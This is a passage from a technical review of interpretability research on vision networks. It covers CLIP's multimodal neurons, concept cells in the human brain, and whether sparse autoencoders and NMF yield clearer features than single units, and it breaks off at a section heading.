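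Bau and colleagues consider widening a layer as a possible way to make networks more interpretable. With more units, fewer concepts would have to share one. But a wider layer also has more chances to match a concept by luck, so finding more labelled units in a layer of 512 units than in one of 256 doesn't by itself show a stronger link between concepts and axes. We would need to rotate both layers and see which one loses more labelled units.

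### A training rule that builds in separate groups

Most of the networks discussed so far learn by backpropagation, which uses the error at the output to adjust every layer. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ask whether a more local rule would produce units with a single meaning. In their method, each layer learns separately to respond strongly to the sum of two images from the same broad category and weakly to the sum of two images from different categories.

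They trained three such layers on the outputs of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. Each broad category, such as dogs, has its own group of units, and an image goes only to the group for its category.

A language model described the 20 images that most activated each unit and proposed a common theme. Two language models then scored the unit by judging what fraction of the descriptions fitted the theme, and their average scores over 430 units were 0.83 and 0.82. Units in the first layer tended to respond to particular objects, such as eggnog, and some in the third layer to backgrounds, such as water behind the main subject.

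These scores don't show that the local rule is what ties concepts to units. Tang and colleagues chose the 430 units partly because their strongest images resembled each other, so high scores are unsurprising. Using only the top 20 images also leaves out nearly all of a unit's responses, a weakness Gale and colleagues found with the top 60. The separate groups already assign dogs and vehicles to different units, whatever the learning rule. A fair comparison would train the same groups by backpropagation and score a random sample of units from each version.

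The units are also new ones attached to CLIP, so they are not evidence about CLIP's own units. When Tang and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch with the method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.8%, well below the 87.9% reached with backpropagation.

### What networks trained on different tasks can tell us

The training task seems to matter as well. Bau and colleagues found more units for objects and other high-level concepts in an AlexNet trained on scenes than in one trained on objects. The labels may not be the cause, because the two training sets also differ in the number and content of their photographs. Scene photographs contain more objects to learn about, whatever the network has to predict.

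Bau and colleagues also compared AlexNets trained with and without human labels and found that interpretability varied with the task. Fong and Vedaldi gained more from combining filters in self-supervised networks than in supervised ones, which would be consistent with human labels tying concepts to single filters. But those networks, too, differed in training data as well as task.

A newer comparison of six vision transformers, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), does not test this account, although its results seem to support it. The researchers analysed responses from 377 people, who saw images that strongly activated a feature and heatmaps of where it responded. In one task, people clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how similar different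 people's descriptions were.

| Network | What it learned from | Location score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Images with class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Images with class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

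People found the features of the network trained on class labels easier to understand than those of all four networks of the same size trained in other ways. Colin and colleagues tested directions learned by a sparse autoencoder rather than the networks' own units, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. The results suggest that training on class labels makes a network's features easier for people to understand, but they leave open whether those features lie on single units. With only six networks, it is also hard to separate the effect of labels from that of the training images. Colin and colleagues also found that features confined to small parts of an image were easier to understand, and DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored well above DINOv2.

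### Do larger or more capable networks have clearer units?

Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that more capable vision models don't necessarily have units that are easier to interpret. As Colin and colleagues describe the study, it covered 80 units in each of nine models. People saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly.

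Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this test. They repeated the test on two of the nine networks, replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants could apparently rule out the wrong image by working out what the unit doesn't respond to.

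The advantage differs between networks, so it affects how they compare. In the original study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Measured from the new baselines, the order reverses, with the transformer 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet-50 23 points above its own. The original ranking is therefore poor evidence about which design has clearer units, and the other seven networks may also have different baselines.

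A 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann and colleagues replaced human judges with an automatic measure of how similar images look. According to Colin and colleagues, most of the difference between networks came from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret. Two networks could therefore have equally good detectors for dogs and wheels but different average scores, because one has more units that respond to unrelated things. The average over a network therefore doesn't show whether a particular concept has its own unit.

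## Do CLIP's multimodal neurons encode people and ideas in single units?

OpenAI's CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for a sentence. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture's list is more similar to its own caption's list than to the lists for other captions.

Matching images with captions rewards more abstract features than sorting photographs into classes does. A photograph of a politician at a microphone is hard to match with its caption unless the network can tell who is speaking. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, add that models of text tend to learn features for whole topics, so in CLIP either the text encoder has to give these up or the image encoder has to develop visual counterparts. This explanation is plausible, but matching captions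 may not be the only way to get such features. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes a language model whose own weights were trained only on text but which has units that respond to particular image features and push the output towards related words.

### One unit for photographs, drawings and words

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, focusing on the mid-sized RN50-x4, where this layer has about 2,560 units. For each unit, they looked at the images that activated it most, at computer-generated images designed to activate it, and at the English words that activated it most when printed as pictures. The image encoder receives text only as part of a picture, so a "multimodal" unit is one that responds both to pictures of a thing and to pictures of its written name.

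The best-known example is unit 244 in the CLIP model RN50-x4. It responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the printed word "spider". By contrast, a unit from Inception, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawn faces or text. Another CLIP unit responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. A happiness unit responds to smiles and the word "joy". Units for regions of the world respond to city names, architecture and clothing, and many also respond to the region's location on an unlabelled map.

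To see how typical such units are, Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 from this layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% to be polysemantic with some interpretable parts, and the remaining 6% to be uninterpretable. With a sample this small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. According to Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021), Goh said that a majority of CLIP's units also show evidence of being multimodal.

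These judgements rest mostly on each unit's strongest responses, the same kind of evidence that made Gale's butterfly unit look like a reliable detector. They also depend on how strictly we define a label. In RN50-x4, 64 units (2.5%) have top five words that are all geographic names. Counting units with less direct words, such as "hockey" for Canada, raises the share of regional units to about 4%, and a looser definition raises it to 8%.

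### What the weaker responses show

For three units, Goh and colleagues studied images from the full range of responses, not just those that activated the unit most strongly. They divided each unit's range into equal steps, from the most negative response (before the ReLU) to the most positive, and drew the same number of images from each step. To fill the most extreme steps, they had to run millions of images through the network. Someone then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. They labelled about 650 images for a Donald Trump unit and more than 400 for a unit they call "East Africa".

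| Unit | Strongest responses | Weaker responses | Responses below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Over 90% related to Trump | Associates such as Mike Pence | Rainbow flags, Martin Luther King Jr., some musicians and video games |
| Mental illness | Low moods and mental illness, including words such as "depression" | Sad or stressed faces, drugs | Sport, pets, travel |
| East Africa | Flags, country names and other national symbols | Mostly people's ethnicity | Other countries' symbols, weapons |

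The 90% figure applies to images that activate the Trump unit more than 30 standard deviations above zero, where a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the unit's responses. Goh and colleagues did not sort images this way for the Spider-Man unit, so its description as a Spider-Man unit is based on the images that activate it most strongly.

The East Africa unit shows why the weaker responses matter. Moderate responses are far more common than strong ones, so most of the pictures that noticeably activate this unit do so because of people's appearance, not national symbols. The unit's name is also doubtful, because the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa.

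This method can't measure how many images of the concept the unit misses, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge. The precision scores that Zhou's group used in 2014 have the same limitation. Labelling images that activate the unit weakly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 10,000 images out of ten million relate to Trump, and most of them activate the unit only weakly. They would make up about 0.1% of the images with activations near zero, so a small sample of those images would probably contain none.

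A second test partly fills this gap. Goh and colleagues searched the web for pictures of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone, and recorded the unit's typical response to each person. Trump's pictures activated it most, and among the others, it generally responded more strongly to those people associate more closely with him. So the unit distinguishes Trump from the other ten in clear photographs of faces. But the researchers had removed unclear pictures by hand, and CLIP has to tell apart many more than eleven people. The unit may be sufficient for detecting Trump in clear photographs, but nobody has counted its misses and false alarms over a whole collection, as Gale and colleagues did for AlexNet.

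The Trump unit also responds to Pence, so it isn't exclusive to Trump. The Spider-Man unit also responds to ordinary spiders and to other characters from the films and comics. Goh and colleagues therefore compare these units to topics, where the person is the strongest example but not the only one. They reject the term "grandmother neuron" because of these associations, although Bowers's definition of the term allows weak responses to similar things.

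### Concept cells in the human brain

Goh and colleagues took the idea of a multimodal unit from recordings of human neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight people with epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to find where the seizures began. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a neuron respond, and in a later session they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures.

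They recorded 993 units, each a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. One neuron responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her printed name. Only eight of the 132 units responded to both a person and that person's name.

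Many of these units come close to being sufficient. For each of the 51, the researchers estimated the probability that a picture of its preferred subject would get a stronger response than a picture of something else. The median was 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But eight of the 51 responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Quian Quiroga and colleagues call a unit's response invariant if different views of one subject are its main trigger, even if something else also triggers it.

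### What a small sample of pictures implies

Quian Quiroga and colleagues also argued that even the units that seemed selective for one person probably respond to others. A session lasts about half an hour and covers a tiny part of what a patient can recognise. If each neuron responded to only one person or thing, the researchers would have been very lucky to show the right picture so often.

We can put invented numbers to this. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and the researchers show 100 of them. If every neuron responded to exactly one, only 1% of the neurons would respond during the session. Suppose that 10% respond instead. If each neuron responds to a share a of all the things the patient knows, the probability that it responds to at least one of 100 is

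1 − (1 − a)¹⁰⁰.

Setting this equal to 0.10 gives *a* ≈ 0.1%, so a typical neuron would respond to about ten of the 10,000 things. Likewise, about one neuron in a thousand would respond to any given person, or about a million neurons in a region with a billion.

The result depends on the pictures being a fair sample. In the actual sessions, researchers chose some of the pictures after interviewing the patient, and very familiar subjects probably activate more neurons, so a calculation like this may overstate how many things a neuron responds to. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) used a similar probabilistic analysis and found the recordings consistent with each neuron responding to a small fraction of stimuli. In 2008, Quian Quiroga's group therefore described the code as sparse but not made of grandmother cells. The Aniston neuron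 fits this view, because the next day it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

The argument doesn't apply directly to CLIP. It works for the brain because researchers choose a short list of pictures before they know what a neuron prefers, so frequent matches need an explanation. With CLIP, researchers pick a unit first and then search millions of images for the ones that activate it most. They always find something this way, so they can't infer from finding Spider-Man what else the unit responds to.

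CLIP researchers can also look for a unit's other responses, so they have less need to infer them. They found that the Donald Trump unit responds to Mike Pence, much as the Jennifer Aniston neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow.

A weaker form of the sampling problem remains, because people label only a few hundred images per unit. If unrelated content makes up 5% of the images at the top of a unit's range, and someone labels 30 of those images, there is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that none of the 30 shows it. Labeling more images would fix this in CLIP, but researchers have limited time with a patient.

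The brain recordings also provide little evidence about what the brain uses these neurons for. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. They suggest that the neurons help to form long-term memories, so a neuron that reliably responds to Halle Berry may not be needed to recognise her.

Later recordings show that groups of neurons in the same region also carry information about broader categories. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, showed 25 patients 100 images from ten categories. Classifiers trained on the activity of many neurons could identify the categories of images not used in training. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) also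 found a distributed code for categories across groups of neurons. These findings are compatible with highly selective neurons for individuals because, as in Plaut and McClelland's argument, a code can be nearly local for people and distributed for kinds of thing.

### People and emotions without their own units

Goh and colleagues say that CLIP represents the "vast majority" of people it recognises with combinations of units, often units for related things, rather than a unit for each person. For example, the Trump unit helps to represent Pence, and they found a unit for *Friends* that responds to Aniston but none for Aniston herself.

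CLIP models differ in which people and regions have their own unit. Trump is the only person for whom the researchers found a unit in every model, and they suspect that training data from 2016 instead of 2019 would also have produced one for Hillary Clinton. Every model has an Australia unit, but some have no unit for the United Kingdom and seem to cover it with one for Europe. If a model can recognise the UK without a dedicated unit, then a UK unit in another model is probably a result of chance and training data rather than a requirement for recognising the UK.

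CLIP has dozens of emotion units, but English has many more words for emotions. To find out how CLIP combines units to represent the rest, Goh and colleagues approximated how well a picture matches a caption as a weighted sum of the image units' responses, divided by the lengths of the picture's and the caption's vectors. The weights play the same role as a Net2Vec concept vector, but they come from CLIP's text encoder rather than a probe trained on labelled images. The objection that a probe may have assembled the concept itself is therefore much weaker here.

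They computed these weights for captions such as "I am feeling jealous" and then searched for the few units that best separated each emotion from the others. Some of the results read like equations:

- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick
- surprised = celebration + shock

These equations make the code look simpler than it is. The original weights cover the whole layer, but the search is designed to favour short lists, and Goh and colleagues also removed some units by hand. Because the search selects units that separate the emotion words from each other, the "success" and "grumpy" units may be enough to distinguish "jealous" from "bored" but not to find jealous people in photographs.

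Some equations also include units that aren't part of the emotion's definition. The equation for "embarrassed" includes a unit for the years 2000 to 2012, and the one for "pressured" includes a unit for Asian culture. CLIP apparently uses such associations to match captions, so a working combination can include stereotypes as well as parts of the concept.

The results for ImageNet's classes are similar. Goh and colleagues fitted a sparse probe that used only three units per class on average. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A classifier without this limit was right on its first prediction for 74.2% of images. Many of the chosen units also represent categories broader than a single class. The probe uses one dog unit as evidence for huskies, miniature pinschers and border collies, so other units must help to distinguish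 the breeds. CLIP may therefore encode "dog" in something close to a single unit, but "border collie" in a combination of units.

### Units with mixed content

Many CLIP units are polysemantic, and some mix concepts that share only a word or part of one. Goh and colleagues found a unit that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another that responds to actors and velociraptors. They call these units "conjoined" and suggest that the concepts may have been hard to tell apart early in training, before CLIP had learned to read whole words. They don't rule out coincidence, because a network with thousands of units and many possible meanings for each will produce some odd pairs.

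If the explanation is right, the Philadelphia unit is left over from an early confusion rather than a way to save space through superposition. It would still respond to photographs of both places, so a researcher who looked only at the photographs, not the printed words, would probably miss the connection.

Goh and colleagues had the general impression that CLIP's units were easier to interpret than random directions. This impression is weaker evidence than the rotation tests on AlexNet.

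### Does CLIP's output depend on these units?

In one check on the emotion equations, Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a blank image, directly raised the response of the top unit in each equation, and confirmed that the match with the corresponding emotion word improved. So the units influence the output. But any unit with a positive weight should have this effect if the equation is accurate, and the check doesn't show how much worse CLIP would perform without the unit.

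Their experiments with misleading text suggest a larger role for single units. They noticed that a unit for piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs, and that a unit for waste containers responds to "trash". So they printed such text eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. CLIP's top answer changed to piggy bank for 36.4% of the images with dollar signs, to Siamese cat for 46.5% with "meow", and to waste container for 95.4% with "trash".

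A unit's responses led the researchers to find mistakes by CLIP that few people would have predicted from the photographs alone. But text changes many units at once, so we can't attribute the mistakes to that unit. Goh and colleagues found other attacks by trying the names of classes, and adding the word "shark" made CLIP classify 62.2% of images as great white sharks. A better test would be to print "trash" on the photographs while holding the waste-container unit at its original value. If the attack still worked, other units would be enough to cause the mistake.

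### The effects of units in a CLIP transformer

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) looks more closely at how CLIP uses its units, mainly in ViT-B-32, a version whose image encoder is a vision transformer rather than a ResNet. Ablating one unit in this model reveals little, because many units encode the same concept and can make up for the missing one. The units also have almost no direct effect on the output. Most of their influence passes through later attention heads, which copy information from the patches of an image to the position where CLIP forms its output.

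Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measure the part of a unit's influence that takes this route. They add up, over all patches and all later heads,

(the unit's response at the patch) × (the head's attention to the patch) × (a fixed vector for that unit and head).

If a unit responds with 10 at a patch and a head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.3, the unit adds 3 times the fixed vector to the output through that head. The unit's second-order effect is the total of these contributions.

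To see how much these effects matter, they replaced the effects of all the units in layer 9 with their averages at once, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the units' responses and let the later layers react, accuracy was 52.3%. The later layers can apparently compensate for much of the loss, so an ordinary ablation understates what the units contribute.

Each unit's second-order effect was large for fewer than 2% of images. Replacing the effect with its average on all the other images hardly changed accuracy, but doing so on the images with the largest effects lowered accuracy considerably. This partly supports labelling units by strong examples, because the weak ones matter little to this model's output. The Trump unit's weak responses to Pence may still matter, since that unit is in a different layer of a different network.

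Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each unit's effect on the output with one fixed direction, scaled by a different amount for each image, and lost almost no accuracy. In principle, the direction itself could have changed from image to image. They also described each direction as a weighted sum of words or short descriptions, which was possible because CLIP represents captions in the same space as its output.

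The words assigned to unit 4 in layer 9, such as "snowy" and "frost", are closely related. Unit 2914 is assigned "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its full descriptions include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The images on which it has its largest effects include cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that single units encode several concepts, which are often unrelated.

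The word lists alone are not strong evidence for this. The method needed 128 descriptions per unit to come close to CLIP's original accuracy, so the top four cover only part of each direction. A later description can also correct an error left by an earlier one rather than name a separate concept. Cars and yachts might even be one concept, such as expensive transport, that the word list lacks.

A better test, by Gandelsman and colleagues, used the overlaps to make CLIP misclassify images. To get dogs classified as deer, they took the 100 units most relevant to telling the two apart and collected other words associated with these units. A language model used some of the words to describe scenes with a dog, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. CLIP classified 22.7% of the pictures as deer, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random units. For ships and trucks,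 the rates were 5.7% and 0%. The success rates are modest, but they show that the mixed content of these units affects how CLIP classifies images.

The overlaps matter because CLIP relies on many such units together. Gandelsman and colleagues also outlined objects in photographs by averaging the activation maps of the 200 units whose directions best matched the object's name, positively or negatively. This worked slightly better than the best earlier method, with a mean IoU of 59.0% against 58.1%. They don't report a score for the best single unit, so we can't tell how many of the 200 were necessary.

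These findings are less favourable to single units than those of Goh and colleagues. The difference may come partly from architecture, since Goh's group studied units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, while most of the units Gandelsman's group studied are inside the later blocks of a transformer. It may also come partly from the type of evidence, since Goh's group mostly examined what activates a unit and Gandelsman's examined how a unit affects the output.

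### Multimodal concepts in newer models

Newer vision-language models take a picture and text as input and respond in text. Recent studies of these models often examine directions learned by sparse autoencoders rather than the models' own units. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) did this for LLaVA-NeXT in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*. They analysed the first 5,000 of their autoencoder's 131,072 learned directions.

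For each direction, Lanza and colleagues collected the five examples whose picture patches activated it most on average, and the five whose words did. Another model generated a concept for each set. If the two concepts were similar enough in meaning, they labelled the direction multimodal. By this rule, 132 directions were multimodal (fewer than 5% of those labelled), 470 were visual and 2,291 textual.

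That doesn't contradict Goh's claim that most of CLIP's units are multimodal. CLIP's image encoder receives words only as shapes in a picture, whereas LLaVA-NeXT receives text separately, so a direction must respond to both images and text to count as multimodal. The number also depends heavily on the similarity cut-off. Of the 249 directions with both a visual and a textual concept, 223 would be multimodal at a cut-off of 0.7, 132 at the chosen 0.8, and only 23 at 0.9.

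## Do learned dictionaries give better units than neurons?

Net2Vec needs labelled pictures of a concept to find the concept's direction, so it can't find anything that Broden leaves out, such as the farm-animal torsos that one AlexNet filter seems to detect. Dictionary learning searches a layer's activations, without labels, for a set of directions called a dictionary, so that each activation is roughly the sum of a few of them. People name the directions afterwards, if they can. Wang's clusters in VGG-16 were an early version of this idea. Unlike a learned rotation, a dictionary can have more directions than the layer has units.

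### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Suppose we run n pictures through a layer with p units and write the responses in a table A, with one row per picture and one column per unit. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table as

A ≈ ZDᵀ,

where D has p rows and k columns, Z has n rows and k columns, and neither contains a negative number. Each column of D is a direction, written as weights over the units. The matching column of Z says how strongly each picture contains that direction. NMF looks for the Z and D that make the squared differences between A and ZDᵀ add up to as little as possible.

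NMF allows no negative values, so its directions can only add to each other. It could never learn the direction in the earlier dog example, where Net2Vec gave a grass filter a weight of −2 to cancel false positives. The restriction suits layers that follow a ReLU, whose responses are never negative either. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues chose NMF partly for this reason in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024). Other methods can learn directions with negative weights, but no activation in such a layer could point in those directions.

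### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, most of which should be zero. For an activation x, in the notation of Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The list z gives the strength of each learned feature, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. In the simplest version, training minimises

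‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the use of many features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the K strongest features for each activation.

An invented layer with two units, A and B, shows how three features can share two units. A dog gives a response of 10 on A, a boat gives 10 on B, and a lamp gives 6 on A and 8 on B. Neither unit is exclusive to one thing. An SAE could separate them with these three features (b_pre is zero here):

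- dog = ReLU(A − ¾B)
- boat = ReLU(B − 4⁄3 A)
- lamp = ReLU(2.5A + 2.5B − 25)

| Picture | A | B | Dog | Boat | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lamp | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Faint lamp | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint dog (6) with a faint boat (8) | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The lamp feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), so a strength of 10 rebuilds (6, 8) exactly. The units' axes could rebuild it just as well with strengths of 6 and 8, but the penalty would be 14λ instead of 10λ. The sparsity penalty therefore gives lamps their own direction without lamp labels.

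The last two rows show where the dictionary fails. The bias that stops the lamp feature from responding to dogs and boats also stops it from responding to faint lamps. A faint dog with a faint boat gives the same two numbers as a lamp, so no method could distinguish them using only this layer. The dictionary works only if such combinations are rare, which is the same condition that makes superposition workable for the network.

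### Missing curve detectors

The early layers of InceptionV1 are a good place to test SAEs because researchers had already catalogued their units by hand. In one well-studied family, each unit responds to curves of a different orientation, but some orientations had no unit. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five of these layers and tested the learned features on artificial curves of known orientation and radius. Some features matched the known curve units, and others responded to the missing orientations. Combinations of units within a layer detected these curves, so the catalogue of single units had missed them.

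Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE rebuilt this unit mainly from three features, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a larger λ. The third feature's peak response fell, while the other two features' peak responses rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that whether the layer appears to have a double-curve feature depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

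Another unit, which could not be classified in the earlier catalogue, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and more complex striped patterns. A unit for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

Gorton looked at pictures from ten levels of each feature's response, not just the strongest, which avoids the main weakness of Zhou's early labels. But Gorton says these are chosen examples, not a systematic test, so they don't show how many of the layer's units would split this cleanly.

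### Do people find the learned directions clearer?

Colin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of units and learned directions with human participants. (The paper predates the group's study of six vision transformers and was revised in March 2026.) They took 80 units from 43 layers of a ResNet50 and 80 from 11 layers of a VGG16, both trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and used NMF to find ten directions in the whole layer's responses to those images. They then paired the unit with the direction that was most often the strongest.

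The task came from Zimmermann's 2023 study. Participants saw nine strongly exciting images on the right of the screen and nine contrasting images on the left, and chose between two new images. Each participant judged either 40 units or 40 directions. The researchers recruited 481 people and collected 16,835 responses, and the results come from the 392 people who passed the practice and attention checks.

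In the first experiment, the contrasting images were the ones that excited the unit or direction least, as in earlier studies. Colin and colleagues noticed that people could then succeed without seeing any pattern. For example, if the images on the left were mostly of monkeys, a participant could rule out the new image containing a monkey. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore chose weakly exciting images from the same ImageNet categories as the images on the right, or from the closest broader category that had enough such images.

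| Experiment | Network | Correct with units | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, without the control | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with the control | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with the control | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions did better than single units in all three experiments, and controlling for categories widened the gap in ResNet50 from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. In the second experiment, if participants either saw the pattern or guessed, they saw it in about 52% of trials with units and 70% with directions. So the improvement is substantial, but people could also make sense of many single units.

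Colin and colleagues checked whether the network uses the clearer directions by estimating how sensitive its class score was to each unit and each direction. In ResNet50, the score was about equally sensitive to units and directions, and in VGG16 it was slightly more sensitive to directions.

The gap could be smaller or larger than it looks. NMF learned each direction from 300 images that could later appear in the trials, but the unit was not tuned this way. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and found that the control had worked only in part. Given their later test with uninformative images, the 50% baseline for guessing is probably too low. Because the images on the right came from the top 150 in each ranking, the experiments show that a direction's strongest images have a clearer theme than a unit's, but not that the direction misses fewer dogs or lamps.

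Accuracy for learned directions rose with layer depth, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the benefit of dictionaries grows with depth. This fits the idea that units in deeper layers combine more concepts, but with 80 units per network, the difference in VGG16 between 0.24 and 0.38 could easily be due to chance.

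### Why the choice of directions changed the ranking

ResNet50 was clearer than VGG16 when judged by learned directions (85.1% against 81.5%), although the two networks were about equally clear when judged by units. An earlier automated comparison based on units had put VGG16 slightly ahead. Colin and colleagues suggest that judging ResNet50 by its units understates its clarity because its features are spread over more units than VGG16's.

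To test this, they measured how close each learned direction lies to a single unit. For a direction d in a layer of p units, the score is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. The score is 1 if all the weight is on one unit and 0 if every unit has the same weight. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's directions were somewhat more spread out.

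An average of 0.40 is hard to interpret, though, because very different directions can have that score. In a layer of 256 units, a direction with equal weights on 100 units and none on the rest would score 0.40. Its cosine similarity with each of those 100 units would be only 0.10, so the units would be nearly useless as labels for it. A direction with a weight of 1 on one unit and 0.044 on each of the other 255 would also score 0.40, but its cosine similarity with the main unit would be 0.82, so that unit would need only a modest correction.

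Colin and colleagues treat the lower score as a sign of greater superposition, but it could also come from composition or from features that don't line up with the units. Ten directions are too few to show that a layer has more features than units. The ranking is also based on a difference of 3.6 points between only two networks. The result is a good reason not to rank networks by their units alone, but it is weak evidence about which network has more superposition.

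### Scoring directions without people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so other researchers have used automatic scores to compare many more directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scores a direction by taking the five images that activate it most and using another image network to measure how visually similar they are. This score predicted human judgements of ResNet50 units moderately well in early layers, so the paper concentrates on an early layer with 256 units, in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

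They found directions with k-means, as Wang's group had. The resulting 256 directions scored higher than the 256 units and higher than directions from NMF or an SAE. Using 128 or 512 clusters made little difference. The gain was largest when they judged similarity by colour and smallest when they judged it by object class, which suggests that much of the gain came from simple visual properties, as expected in an early layer.

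Klindt and colleagues also added units together in pairs. Most sums were less clear than the better unit of the pair, but some were clearer, even when the two units' responses were uncorrelated. Units that were already clear gained least from pairing. So even in this layer, combining units helps only some of them, and only in the right combination.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) score how focused a unit or feature is on one thing, without relying on a handful of top images. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by another image network, DINOv2, with more weight on pairs in which both images strongly excite the unit or feature. To check the score, they showed 71 people two sets of images in each of 1,000 questions and asked which set looked more focused on one thing.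 The majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9, so the score is reliable for large differences but not small ones.

They then compared the highest-scoring unit with the highest-scoring SAE feature in five layers of a CLIP vision transformer. The best unit scored 0.01 in every layer. With one type of SAE, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the SAE had as many features as the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. The comparison at equal size is more informative, because an SAE with 64 times as many features has 64 times as many chances to contain a high-scoring one.

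The size of the gap may still mislead, because the score favours features that are usually inactive. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show parrots, and the similarity is 1 between any two parrot pictures and 0 for every other pair. A feature that is active only on the parrots scores 1. Now consider a unit that gives every parrot its highest response and spreads the other 990 pictures evenly over the rest of its range. The right threshold would separate the parrots perfectly, but the unit scores less than 0.001 because the other pictures get nearly all the weight. CLIP's units are rarely inactive, since no ReLU acts on the layers that Pach and colleagues studied. A score of 0.01 therefore doesn't show that the images that activate a unit most strongly are unrelated.

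Pach and colleagues have stronger evidence that SAE features, which are directions found without labels, can affect what a model says about a picture. They tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP as its image encoder. By setting a single SAE feature in that encoder to a chosen value, they could add the feature's concept to LLaVA's answers or suppress it, without changing the language model. They didn't compare SAE features with CLIP's own units.

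### Do the scores agree?

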